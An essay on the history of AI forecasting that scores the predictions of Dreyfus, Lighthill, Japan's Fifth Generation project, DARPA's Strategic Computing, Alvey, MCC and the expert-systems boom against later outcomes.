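Minsky and Papert wrote about the limits of one kind of machine. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, and James Lighthill, the mathematician who reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council, dismissed much larger parts of the field. Both made forecasts, and it would be unfair to score Simon's to the year while holding his critics to a looser standard because they were broadly right.

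Dreyfus came to AI through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate its AI work, led by Newell and Simon, who vigorously criticised his report.

### What Dreyfus said programs lacked

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had in each case begun with dramatic success on easy tasks and then run into unexpected difficulties. Newell, Shaw and Simon announced a chess program in 1958, and in October 1960 it lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Gelernter, whose geometry program was then new, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but in 1963 they were not. Dreyfus compared the researchers to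 alchemists, who had distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then tried for centuries to turn lead into gold.

He thought these difficulties had a common cause. People avoid the combinatorial explosion by handling information in ways that programs could not:

- They use "fringe consciousness", a vague awareness of things they aren't attending to. A chess player whom Simon had recorded began by noticing an undefended rook. Dreyfus argued that the player could not have checked every piece in turn to find it. Cues from all over the board drew his attention there, and only then did he start counting out moves.
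- They tell what is essential in a problem from what is accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon had a program that planned its proofs by ignoring inessential operations, but they had sorted the twelve operations into eight essential and four inessential ones themselves, before the program started.
- They tolerate ambiguity, making a meaning only as precise as the situation requires. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, who might be a mile away.

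Recognising a face or an artistic style, he thought, takes all of these together.

### Programs of the day and digital computers as such

Dreyfus was at first fairly careful about the programs of 1965. He wrote that only experiment could show how much progress faster machines and cleverer heuristics would bring, and that the slowdown suggested "the boundary may be near". Twenty pages later he wrote that the boundary "is near" and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion".

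His argument about digital computers in general was bolder. A digital computer needs separate, unambiguous pieces of information, and everyday problems don't supply them. Someone betting on a horse usually considers its age, jockey and past results, but the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. A machine could never finish checking every such possibility, but if it left some out, it would sometimes miss the decisive fact. A program to pick out the relevant facts would need another program to tell it what was relevant, and so on without end. Language posed a similar problem. Each word's meaning depends partly on the other words, so a machine that has to settle the others before it can settle any one of them can't begin.

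Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of a brain, but nobody knew the equations, and he thought solving them would take too long. He sorted intelligent activities into four areas and said what digital computers could do in each.

| Area | Examples | What Dreyfus expected | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memorising nonsense syllables, looking up words | Success | Came true |
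| Simple formal | Noughts and crosses, checkers, elementary logic | Further progress | Came true |
| Complex formal | Chess, go, proofs in richer mathematics | Very limited success | Wrong for chess by 1997, for go by 2016 and for proofs by 2026 at the latest |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translation, distorted patterns, ill-defined problems | No success | Wrong for translation and pattern recognition; largely wrong for the rest |

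### The game against MacHack

Dreyfus had written that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". In 1967 Papert arranged for him to play MacHack VI, and Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers reprinted the game with that phrase as its only comment. Dreyfus protested that this misquoted him, because he had been describing existing programs, not making a prediction.

Dreyfus's objection was fair, because the sentence was about the programs he knew of in 1965, and a stronger program two years later doesn't make it false. The story comes from Papert's *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Papert was hostile to Dreyfus, but even in his account Dreyfus objected to the quotation and not to the result. One win over a philosopher of unknown playing strength is much weaker evidence about chess programs than MacHack's tournament rating of 1400.

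The game was stronger evidence against the forecast that the boundary was near. Papert argued that it left Dreyfus with a dilemma. If Dreyfus said that a program playing creditable tournament chess was not a significant development, he was only denying that machines would be superhuman, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human competence were not deluded. If he said that it was significant, his way of locating the boundary had failed almost at once, and nobody had reason to trust it elsewhere.

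This seems right for chess but less convincing for translation, where Dreyfus had Bar-Hillel's detailed argument to rely on and progress did take decades. Papert's claim that "there is no stagnation" also fits chess much better than translation.

Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about every possible digital computer from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what one with a million times the capacity might do. Papert also pointed out that the racecourse argument shows only that machines can't be infallible, since a person who hasn't heard about the goldenrod will lose the bet too.

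### Dreyfus's claims in 2026

Looking back on the early forecasts, Muehlhauser calls Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of that period and guesses that he would have found it persuasive at the time, though he isn't confident of that. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, who were severe about the Dartmouth proposal, also judged Dreyfus favourably.

Dreyfus deserves credit for his criticism of the methods of his day. Hand-written rules never produced good general translation or reliable recognition of everyday objects. His 1965 judgment on those subjects held up for more than forty years, a better record than any optimist of the time had.

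Dreyfus's claim that machines able to handle the non-formal area "could not be digital computers" has failed. The neural networks that now translate, recognise faces and hold conversations all run on digital computers, and nobody had to solve the equations of the brain to build them.

Dreyfus's argument about language went wrong when he assumed that a machine built from definite symbols must give every word a definite meaning. Papert called this kind of reasoning a pun, because a symbol can be definite while the number it stands for is unknown. A neural translation network adjusts its representations of all the words together, so it doesn't have to fix the meaning of any one word first. The endless series of planning programs also turned out to be unnecessary, because training on examples teaches a network what to ignore.

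Dreyfus came very close to this. He wrote that people learn non-formal skills from examples and use them without relying on rules, and he quoted Shannon's hope for a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". A later essay by Dreyfus and his brother contrasts the symbolic school with a rival one that simulated neurons and took learning as its model of intelligence. In his defence, a neural network is arguably the different sort of computer he was waiting for, simulated on an ordinary one. But in 1965 he had considered simulation and dismissed it as impracticable, so this argument supports his description of the method but not his forecast.

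Dreyfus had less excuse on chess. He observed that wherever anyone had compared the two, programs without heuristics had done at least as well as programs with them. This suggested that machines might succeed by searching in their own way, but he concluded that when a program discards moves to save time, "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot". He conceded that for chess this was only a practical objection, and faster machines have since removed it.

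### Lighthill's three categories

By the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research. The main centre was Edinburgh, where Donald Michie had become director of a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception in 1966 (Royal Society, *Brain boxes*, 2025). Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer. The Council's chairman, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill, a specialist in fluid dynamics, for an outsider's view. Lighthill spent 39 days on the work and was paid £12.60 a day.

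In *What is science for?* (2020), Agar shows that the Council steered this apparently independent review at the start. He also traces the review's criticisms to Lighthill's career-long principle that the best research stays close to practical problems.

The Council published the review with four replies as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A, advanced automation, aimed to replace people at useful tasks such as reading print or assembling products. Category C used computers to study the brain and the mind. Category B, "building robots", covered anything that mimicked human abilities without doing a useful job, including chess programs. Its justification was that it bridged A and C, and Lighthill thought that without this bridge AI was not a single field.

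Lighthill found respectable if disappointing progress in A and C, and very little in B. His main explanation was the combinatorial explosion, which he wrote quickly cancelled out the benefit of a faster computer in theorem proving. Programs succeeded only when people had built in extensive knowledge of one narrow problem, as in one that worked out chemical structures from measurements of molecular fragments. He admired Terry Winograd's program, which discussed coloured blocks on an imaginary table in ordinary English. But a large computer could only just manage a slow conversation about the blocks, and he expected the explosion to make the same methods fail on any much wider subject.

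He also quoted unnamed "able and respected scientists" who had written to him in 1972. They thought "an all-purpose intelligence on a human-scale knowledge base" was possible in the 1980s, and that machine intelligence could possibly exceed human intelligence by 2000. Since they called these possibilities, neither counts as a miss under strict scoring. Read as forecasts, both missed. If the language models of 2023 count as the all-purpose intelligence, the lateness ratio for the end of the 1980s is 3. For machines that exceed people in all areas by 2000, the ratio is already more than 1.9.

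### The replies

Michie complained in print that Lighthill had not consulted the leading Americans. Lighthill's acknowledgements named them only because he had read their work. Using an example from Lighthill's own subject, Michie argued that aerodynamics, not "building wind-tunnels", is the bridge between aircraft engineering and the study of bird flight. Wind tunnels are equipment for testing aerodynamic theory, and he saw robots and chess programs as equipment for testing a general theory of intelligence, which he admitted was still primitive. Agar points out the irony that Michie's own earlier survey for the Council had mapped the field in almost the same way, with a bridge in the middle.

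The other replies were mixed. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wanted B to stand for basic research, but thought much of the British work was about seven years behind that of the main American laboratories. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with Lighthill.

The BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in June 1973, with Michie, John McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory facing Lighthill. The programme note, *Professor Sir James Lighthill argues that The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, describes him as very pessimistic about giving robots anything like human intelligence, even with the largest computers. McCarthy (1973), in *Outline of Debate Presentation*, planned to answer that AI studies intellectual mechanisms independently of their applications and of how people or animals implement them. Lighthill had not stated this view, even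 to reject it.

McCarthy developed the point in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He argued that chess seems to require looking ahead whether the player is made of neurons or transistors, so researchers can study looking ahead for its own sake. He added that they had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. Lighthill had cited automatic aircraft landing as a triumph of conventional engineering, and McCarthy replied that it worked because radio signals guided the aircraft to a clear, straight runway. He said that landing on a dirt strip that might have cows on it, or driving a car in ordinary surroundings, would need AI.

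He was right about the cars, and he admitted faults on his own side. He wrote that too many papers announced that a computer had done something new without explaining how. Inventors of general problem-solving schemes had published predictions with specific dates, and those predictions had failed. He wished they would state their hopes more cautiously.

### The effect on British funding

According to a history Muehlhauser quotes, the report was the basis for a government decision to end support for AI in all but two universities. An overview in the online edition of the *Lighthill Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and the Council that lasted almost a decade, though research continued. The next major British effort followed a review meeting in 1982, after Japan had announced a large programme.

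The report was probably not the only cause, given the Council's guidance. But the Council had other advice. A panel of computer professionals had recommended giving machine intelligence special encouragement, and in May 1973 Nils Nilsson and ten other researchers in the United States wrote to Flowers about the report.

Lighthill never retracted his criticism. In 1982 he maintained that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, with Michie sidelined, and a 1986 interview with him was headlined "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast".

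### Scoring Lighthill

Lighthill's account of the 1960s was mostly fair. McCarthy himself called the field "only moderately successful", and translation and speech recognition had disappointed nearly everyone. But Lighthill was too gloomy about translation. He saw poor prospects for programs versatile enough to be commercially valuable, although the US Air Force was already using the translation program Systran.

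Lighthill did best on general-purpose machines. He endorsed the view that it was unrealistic to expect, before 2000, a general system that could both learn and handle a large body of knowledge. Nobody built one by then, so his forecast was correct. He declined to speculate beyond the end of the century, so the language models of the 2020s don't count against him. If by "mirage" he meant that such machines would never exist, that was a much rasher claim than the one he printed. He gave no date for his remark that robots had "negligible hope" of approaching human hand-eye coordination, but it is still fairly accurate for housework.

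Lighthill made no dated forecast about chess. He reported that the best programs played like county club players and that masters beat them easily, which he found discouraging after 25 years of work. McCarthy answered that if programs were no better by 1978, he would be disappointed and would lose £250, his share of the bet with Levy. Programs were much better by then, but he still lost the bet.

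Lighthill's mistake was to judge chess programs by how well they played and ignore how fast they were improving. He tried to look 25 years ahead, to 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Kasparov. But he understood the method behind strong chess programs better than McCarthy did. He said that the computer contributed speed while people contributed the knowledge in the evaluation function, which describes Deep Blue reasonably well. McCarthy expected that programs would need a flexible way of being given patterns to reach master level, but Belle reached it in 1983 mainly through fast search. Lighthill's description stopped fitting the best programs only after 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself.

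Lighthill also predicted that the field would split, with A joining engineering, C joining psychology and biology, and B losing prestige and then funding. B did lose funding in Britain, but partly because of his own report, so this is poor evidence of foresight. Elsewhere the forecast partly came true for a time, as speech recognition and translation advanced through statistics, with little help from general theories of intelligence. But the field kept its name and continued to grow.

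The advice behind this forecast has held up worst. Lighthill thought that without a successful bridge, A and C were distinct enough to have completely separate funding and departments. He put neural networks in C, as possible models of memory and classification in the brain. Networks developed from those models now do the translation, speech recognition and handwriting recognition that he put in A, and the same kind of network can write programs and prove theorems. Michie was closer to right when he looked for a common body of ideas, although he expected more from the theory of search than from networks that learn.

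## Japan's Fifth Generation project and the programmes launched to match it

In October 1981, Japanese officials and scientists presented a plan for a new kind of computer at an international conference in Tokyo. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) had asked what computers the country would need in the 1990s, and a committee of professors and company engineers, chaired by Tohru Moto-oka of the University of Tokyo, had spent two years on the question. JIPDEC's *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers* (1981) proposed a machine that would reason from a large store of knowledge and communicate with its users in speech, pictures and ordinary language. Engineers counted four earlier generations of computers by their components, from vacuum tubes to microprocessors, so this would be the fifth.

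The committee's reasons were largely economic. Japan had little land, almost no oil and an ageing population, and computers had done little for productivity in farming, fishing, shops and offices. The committee also wanted Japan to lead in computing instead of catching up with others. In 1982 MITI set up the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to run the project. Kazuhiro Fuchi was its director, and the big electronics companies lent it researchers.

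### Computing by inference

An ordinary program is a list of instructions for the computer to carry out in order. In logic programming, the programmer writes down facts and rules, and the computer works out what follows from them. Here are three lines in Prolog, the best-known logic language of the time:

```
parent(hana, ken).
parent(ken, yui).
grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

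The first two lines are facts: Hana is a parent of Ken, and Ken is a parent of Yui. The third is a rule, in which the capital letters can stand for anybody. X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of some Y and Y is a parent of Z. Suppose a user asks for Hana's grandchildren:

1. The computer matches the question with the rule and sets X to Hana. It now needs a child of Hana and a child of that child.
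2. It matches the first of these with the first fact, so Y is Ken.
3. It matches the second with the second fact, so Z is Yui, and that is the answer.

Each step is one logical inference, and a logic machine's speed is measured in logical inferences per second (LIPS). JIPDEC estimated that computers in 1981 ran at 10,000 to 100,000 LIPS, because each inference took them 100 to 1,000 ordinary instructions. The target was 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. At 100 million LIPS, a computer could answer the question about Hana 33 million times a second.

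The number measures only how fast the machine applies its rules, not whether the rules are true or whether anyone has written down enough of them. Speed also doesn't help much against the combinatorial explosion. The committee nevertheless thought slow computers were the most harmful of the obstacles that had limited AI to small vocabularies and narrow subjects.

### What ICOT had built by 1992

ICOT built several parallel inference machines, in which many processors work on one problem at the same time. Its researchers programmed them in KL1, a logic language they developed. When Prolog reaches a dead end, it goes back and tries another rule. This is awkward with hundreds of processors, because some may already have used the result being abandoned. KL1 therefore commits to one rule as soon as that rule's opening test succeeds, and never goes back. This made it practical for writing large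 parallel programs, but programmers had to write their own code for any search through alternatives, which Prolog does automatically.

The main achievements listed in ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* include parallel machines with about 1,000 processors in total, an operating system called PIMOS, a database system, a theorem prover and a legal reasoning program. The legal program took the facts of a criminal case and predicted the possible judgements from written rules and earlier cases. On suitable problems, the parallel machines ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than a single processor.

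The table compares the 1981 targets with these results. The ratios are measured from 1981, with 1990 as the target year. For anything ICOT did not deliver, the ratio uses the year someone else arguably did.

| Subject | Target for 1990 | ICOT by 1992 | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference speed | 100 million to 1 billion LIPS | 100 million LIPS | 1.2 |
| Knowledge base | 100 to 1,000 gigabytes, searched within seconds | Database and knowledge systems tested on biological data, with no size given | Not scored |
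| Translation | Several languages, 100,000 words, 90% accurate, at 30% of the human cost or less | No system listed | 3.9, if the neural systems of 2016 count |
| Speech | A typewriter that takes dictation with 10,000 words and corrects its own errors | No system listed | 1.8, if the dictation program of 1997 counts |
| The game of go | The first amateur master grade | No system listed | 3, if the programs of about 2008 count |
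| Government money | About ¥100 billion over ten years, as widely reported | ¥54.15 billion over eleven years | |

*A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports the actual spending and converts it to $416.54 million. The project received little more than half of the planned ¥100 billion. The dollar figure seems close to the plan, which was worth roughly $450 million in the early 1980s, only because the yen later rose so much.

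The translation target is also vague. If "90% accurate" refers to words, a twenty-word sentence would contain two mistakes on average, and an editor might take nearly as long to correct them as to translate the sentence afresh. If it refers to whole sentences, the target was very ambitious for 1990.

### The project's aims and the aims others gave it

Wolfgang Bibel, a German specialist in automated reasoning, was one of the foreign scientists whom ICOT invited to judge the results. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), he blamed the project's poor reputation abroad on exaggerated expectations. He wrote that the first report had included, for political reasons, a vision of what such computers might do, and that the public had mistaken this vision for the final targets.

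This is partly true. The 1981 committee expected to revise its targets at the end of each stage, and wrote that discovering early that a line of research would fail was as important as success. By 1987 the director was describing a narrower job. In *The FGCS Project and Machine Translation Systems*, Fuchi (1987) said that the project proposed basic technologies for future systems, including translation systems, but he did not promise to deliver a translator.

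JIPDEC itself listed the figures for translation, speech, pictures and go as targets, and called several of them final. Natural-language conversation was part of one of the machine's three basic functions; the other two were inference and the knowledge base. The committee also wrote that people believed robots of the 1990s would have senses and intelligence "approaching those of human beings". That forecast has a lateness ratio of at least 2.5, taking the forecast period as 1981 to the end of 1999. The committee saw signs that fifth-generation computers might make Japan self-sufficient in food. Its longer-term aim, which it did not date, was knowledge processing comparable to that of the human brain.

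Foreign writers mainly added the idea of a contest. In 1983 Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had pioneered expert systems, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book about the project whose subtitle called it Japan's computer challenge to the world. They argued that knowledge was becoming the main source of national wealth, that Japan had understood this first, and that the United States would lose its lead in computing unless it launched its own national effort. Their magazine article *The fifth generation* (1984) opens with Sun Tzu's *The Art of War* and the value of knowledge to a general.

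Japan did hope to lead. JIPDEC expected the project to give the country bargaining power as well as better technology. In the same pages, it also presented the research as a contribution that a rich country owed to the rest of the world. ICOT gave its software away for free in 1992, which suggests that it was not pursuing a monopoly. Feigenbaum also stood to gain from the alarm, because he had helped to found companies that sold expert systems, and an American programme of the kind he wanted would fund research like his.

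### Failure or narrow success

The project can be called a failure because hardly anyone outside the research community used its machines, and in 1992 people still couldn't talk to a computer in Japanese. Uchida (1994) records in *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project* that a committee appointed by MITI rated the results highly as academic work but found them so far from the market's needs that companies could not turn them into products within a few years. Bibel, who called the project an outstanding success, conceded that an economist would have to call it "a total failure", since its economic impact was probably close to zero.

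Bibel thought this the wrong test for basic research. He asked how the world would have differed without the project, and credited it with a great deal. ICOT had reached 100 million LIPS. It had written an operating system of about 133,000 lines in a logic-based language, although most computer scientists thought logic too slow and unsuitable for such work. Hundreds of young researchers from Japanese companies had learned the state of the art and made contacts abroad. Tick (1992) reported in *ICOT Evaluation Report* that most foreign reviewers took a similar view, praising the vision and naming the lack of commercially competitive hardware as the main failure.

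These reviewers were hardly neutral. Bibel admitted that he had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979. The French computer scientist Hervé Gallaire wrote in *Report on FGCS Project* that the scientific success was "not to be disputed", but he acknowledged that the European laboratory he had directed had a lot in common with ICOT. The overseas names in the *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* include Robert Kowalski, Alan Robinson and David Warren, who had done much to create logic programming. The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro, who also attended, compared the workshop in *Report* (1992) to "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another, praised the project and urged the officials to keep ICOT open. Shapiro had no obvious reason to make his colleagues look partisan,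 since he was an insider himself and had invented a forerunner of KL1 while visiting ICOT in 1982.

Their factual claims about speed and software stand up better than their judgements. Bibel thought that logic had made producing software easier "by orders of magnitude", but nobody had tested this by giving the same task to a team using an ordinary programming language. He also wrote that ICOT had met all its core milestones and had dropped only some less central topics, for good reasons. Those topics may have included translation and speech, which had been more central to the project in 1981.

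The fairest scores are probably "met, slightly late" for inference speed and "missed" for translation and speech, which makes the project as a whole "partly met". ICOT built the engine the committee had asked for and showed that many processors could share the work of reasoning. The committee had also expected that a fast enough engine with a large store of written knowledge could understand people. ICOT never properly tested this because it concentrated on the engine.

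### How ordinary processors caught up

In 1981 a machine built specially for logic looked like a good investment. An ordinary processor needed hundreds of instructions for each inference. JIPDEC also argued that processors could not keep getting faster forever, because signals cannot travel faster than light, and that future gains would have to come from new designs that used many processors at once.

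Special machines take so long to build that ordinary computers can overtake them, a problem Bibel described. Suppose engineers design a machine to run logic programs five times as fast as the best ordinary computer, and need four years to finish it. If ordinary computers double in speed every eighteen months, they will be more than six times as fast by then, and the special machine will be slower than they are when it first runs. Makers of ordinary processors could also spread their design costs over millions of customers. In its most expensive year, 1991, the Fifth Generation project spent ¥7.2 billion, about a third of one per cent of what the Japanese electronics and communications industry had spent on research the year before.

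ICOT itself produced the clearest measurements. Its software ran only on its own machines, so from 1993 a follow-on project with 40 researchers, down from 90 in 1991, moved the software to ordinary computers. Uchida reports that KL1 programs reached 2 million LIPS on a Sun workstation and 3.7 million on a machine with a Digital Equipment Corporation processor. The second machine was at least 37 times as fast as the computers of 1981, without any special hardware for logic. It would still have taken 27 of these machines, working together perfectly, to reach 100 million LIPS. But any laboratory could buy one, and at the same rate of doubling a single processor would reach that speed in about 2001.

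The follow-on project did attract users. By late 1994 more than 2,100 people had copied ICOT's free software, and dozens of universities used the new version of KL1 for teaching. Researchers used the theorem prover to settle some open problems about quasigroups, a kind of algebraic structure. The ICOT research centre was due to close in March 1995.

The committee was right about parallel computing, but too early. Single processors kept getting much faster until the mid-2000s, and chips with several processors became standard only then. Bibel was convinced that special machines would eventually become crucial, above all for logic programming, and that the difficulty of writing ordinary software would lead other computer scientists to adopt logic. Special chips did become crucial to AI about twenty years later, but for the multiplications in neural networks rather than for logic programming.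 They also avoided the economic trap because makers sell them in enormous numbers.

### DARPA's Strategic Computing

In October 1983 DARPA published a plan for its Strategic Computing programme and asked for about $600 million for the first five years. Fear of Japan helped persuade Congress, although the programme's goals were military. DARPA planned to develop faster chips, parallel computers, vision, speech recognition and expert systems, and to combine them in one application for each of the armed services. It expected the applications to "pull" the technology by showing researchers what was needed. DARPA spent about $1 billion on the programme over ten years.

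The Army's application was the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an eight-wheeled truck that Martin Marietta built near Denver. It was meant to follow a road in 1985, avoid obstacles in 1986, cross open country in 1987 and drive over a mixture of roads and open country in 1990. It met the first goal modestly, following about a kilometre of road at walking pace. By 1987 it was reaching about 20 kilometres an hour on a road, and it crossed some 600 metres of rough ground at 3 kilometres an hour. It did this on a familiar test site, where shadows and changing light could still mislead its cameras. DARPA wound down the work before the 1990 demonstration, so the full plan was not met. In 2005 five driverless vehicles completed a 212-kilometre DARPA race over desert tracks. If that counts as the final demonstration, the lateness ratio is 3.1.

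The Pilot's Associate was to be a set of cooperating expert systems for an Air Force fighter. One would monitor the aircraft for faults, one would assess threats, and others would suggest tactics, replan the route and select what to show the pilot. By the early 1990s, teams led by Lockheed and McDonnell Douglas had versions running in flight simulators, but the Air Force never put the full system into service, so the goal is probably best scored as partly met.

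The Navy's battle management programme came closest to its goal, though it too succeeded only in part. It produced a useful expert system, which staff at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Hawaii used to track which ships were ready for duty and suggest replacements when one dropped out. Officers already did this job by hand, following rules they could explain, and the information was already on file. A more ambitious system, meant to predict what an enemy might do and compare possible responses during a battle, did not get nearly as far.

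These three results match the order of difficulty that Moravec described at about the same time. The system that only had to reason about lists of ships worked, while the truck had trouble detecting the road.

Strategic Computing's underlying research did better than its applications. The programme helped to pay for the first large parallel computers and for the contests that moved speech recognition towards statistical methods. In 1989 Dean Pomerleau at Carnegie Mellon, one of the universities that worked on the vehicle, trained a small neural network to steer a van from camera pictures. It learned to follow a road from examples, without written rules about what a road looks like. But DARPA did not deliver working systems in the form it had promised Congress. From 1987 a new head of its computing office cut spending on expert systems, and by the early 1990s most of the remaining money was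 going to fast computers for science.

### Alvey and MCC

A British delegation had attended the Tokyo conference and considered joining the Japanese project. Instead, a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom proposed a national programme, which took his name. Companies and universities worked together on chips, software engineering, easy-to-use computers and "intelligent knowledge-based systems". The last phrase avoided "artificial intelligence", which had a bad reputation in Britain after the Lighthill report. The government contributed about £200 million and industry about £150 million.

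Alvey's goals were to advance the technology, to get rival companies and universities to work together, and to make British industry more competitive. The official evaluation, which research-policy specialists at the universities of Sussex and Manchester completed in 1991, found that the programme had done well on the first two. Many projects met their technical aims, and companies that had not worked with universities before the programme continued to do so afterwards. But the programme had not reversed the decline of the British industry. According to the evaluation, it was not solely to blame, because funding research does not make firms invest in turning the results into products, and the government largely rejected a proposal for a successor. The research and cooperation goals therefore count as met and the commercial goal as missed, much as with ICOT.

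In the United States, a group of computer and chip companies founded the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). It began work in 1983 in Austin, Texas, under Bobby Ray Inman, a retired admiral and former director of the National Security Agency. Bibel counts MCC, like Alvey, as a direct consequence of the Japanese project, but the companies were at least as worried about Japan's success with memory chips.

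The members of MCC planned to share the cost of research too long-term for any one of them, then compete to use the results. The research covered chip packaging, chip design, software and advanced computers. Lenat's common-sense project, Cyc, began there in 1984. IBM never joined. The members were reluctant to send their best people or share their best ideas, and often had no use for a result by the time it was ready. MCC produced some useful technology and several new companies, but in the 1990s it moved towards shorter projects that individual members chose and paid for. In 2000 its board voted to dissolve it.

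MCC was founded to pool long-term research, so its drift away from that goal counts as a failure, even though it lasted longer than ICOT. MCC never published dated technical targets like JIPDEC's, so it has no lateness ratio.

### The forecast that Japan would dominate computing

Feigenbaum and McCorduck had forecast Japanese dominance only if America failed to respond. America responded with Strategic Computing and MCC, so strictly speaking their forecast cannot be scored. Many politicians and journalists dropped the condition and expected Japan to lead in computing by the 1990s. They were wrong. By the mid-1990s most of the world's personal computers used American processors and operating systems, and the language models that passed Turing's test in 2025 came from American companies.

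Strategic Computing and MCC deserve little of the credit for the American computer industry's success. Personal computers, cheap processors, packaged software and the internet contributed far more than rule-based reasoning machines, and neither programme was aimed at the first three.

The forecast was understandable in 1983, but Japan's success in manufacturing was weak evidence that the project would succeed. Japanese companies had overtaken Western ones in cars and consumer electronics and were doing the same in memory chips, of which they made most of the world's supply a few years later. In each case they were making a known product better and more cheaply. But nobody knew how to make the fifth-generation computer, and the committee in Tokyo had chosen it partly for that reason, because it wanted Japan to do original research.

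The fear partly came true in Britain, though not through the Fifth Generation project. In 1990 Fujitsu, which had helped to plan the project, used its profits from ordinary computers to buy 80 per cent of ICL, the country's largest computer maker.

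## Expert systems and Cyc

Feigenbaum's case for responding to Japan relied on the success of expert systems. An expert system stores the rules about its subject separately from the general procedure that applies them, so its builders can add a rule without rewriting the rest, at least while there are not too many rules.

### How the rules chain together

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe developed at Stanford in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It had about 500 rules, each with a certainty factor, a number for how strongly the conditions supported the conclusion. Here are three simplified rules of the same kind:

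- A: If the organism is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result of a staining test) and grows without oxygen, it is *Bacteroides* (0.6).
- B: If the organism came from a normally sterile part of the body and entered through the gut, it is *Bacteroides* (0.7).
- C: If the patient has just had bowel surgery, the organism entered through the gut (0.5).

The program starts from the question it has to answer, which organism this is, and works backwards:

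1. It finds rule A and asks for the laboratory results. They fit, so the certainty of *Bacteroides* is 0.6.
2. It finds rule B. The doctor confirms that the sample came from the blood, which is normally sterile, but nobody knows how the organism got in.
3. It looks for a rule that would settle this, finds C, and asks about surgery. The patient has had some, so entry through the gut has a certainty of 0.5.
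4. Rule B now supports *Bacteroides* with a strength of 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. This removes 35 per cent of the remaining doubt, and the total is 0.6 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.74.

XCON, the best-known commercial system, worked forwards from the facts in a customer's order, applying whichever rules fitted until the order was complete.

### The evidence behind the boom

In 1979 Victor Yu and colleagues published a blinded test of MYCIN in the Journal of the American Medical Association. MYCIN, five infectious-disease specialists at Stanford, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each proposed treatment for ten difficult cases of meningitis. Eight outside specialists judged these proposals and the treatments the patients had actually received, without knowing the source of each. The judges found MYCIN's choice acceptable in 52 of 80 judgements. They accepted the Stanford specialists' choices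 between 34 and 50 times, the actual treatments 46 times and the student's choices 24 times.

MYCIN's lead of two judgements in 80 was too small to be meaningful, but the test showed that a program could choose antibiotics for meningitis about as well as specialists at a leading hospital. The test used written case summaries, and no hospital adopted MYCIN for routine use.

XCON had a clearer commercial record. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon wrote it, under the name R1, for the Digital Equipment Corporation, whose customers ordered computers as long lists of parts. XCON added missing parts to the orders and worked out where everything went. By 1986 it was saving an estimated $40 million a year, according to the textbook Muehlhauser quotes. The estimate doesn't show how much an ordinary program for the same job would have saved. Digital also had to revise about half of XCON's rules every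 year as its products changed.

XCON was also far from typical. According to the same textbook, the chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use in 1988, which together saved about $10 million a year, an average of about $100,000 each.

### What sold and what survived

Market researchers in the mid-1980s commonly projected AI sales of several billion dollars a year by about 1990. According to the textbook, the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. That would meet such a forecast early, but the total includes vision systems, robots and specialized hardware. The projections also used different definitions, so the right verdict on them as a group is probably "cannot be scored".

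Fortune magazine was more cautious about what expert systems would do. In 1984 it predicted that they would improve on human experts only in "very specialized and very few" applications, and that a diagnostic system better than any doctor was years and years away. It was right about the diagnostic system and about the applications being specialized. "Very few" seems too low given DuPont's hundred systems, though it is quite possible that most of those only matched human experts.

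The industry's hardware business failed first. Many developers wrote expert systems in Lisp and ran them on Lisp machines, computers built for that language, which could cost around $100,000. *AI winter*, an archived encyclopedia article, dates the collapse of this market to 1987. Ordinary workstations had begun to run Lisp fast enough at a fraction of the price, the same problem that ICOT's inference machines faced. Lisp Machines Inc. went bankrupt in 1987. Symbolics, the largest maker, whose sales had peaked at a little over $100 million a year, went bankrupt in 1993.

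Wilson (2025), in *NLP Meets the World*, summarises the computer scientist James Hendler's three explanations for the AI winter that followed. The first is that hardware became cheaper. The second is that American cuts to research funding in the 1970s took five to ten years to have their full effect, though this is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of millions of dollars that DARPA was adding from 1983. The third is that AI researchers "disowned" expert systems once they worked, in favour of subjects where there had been less progress.

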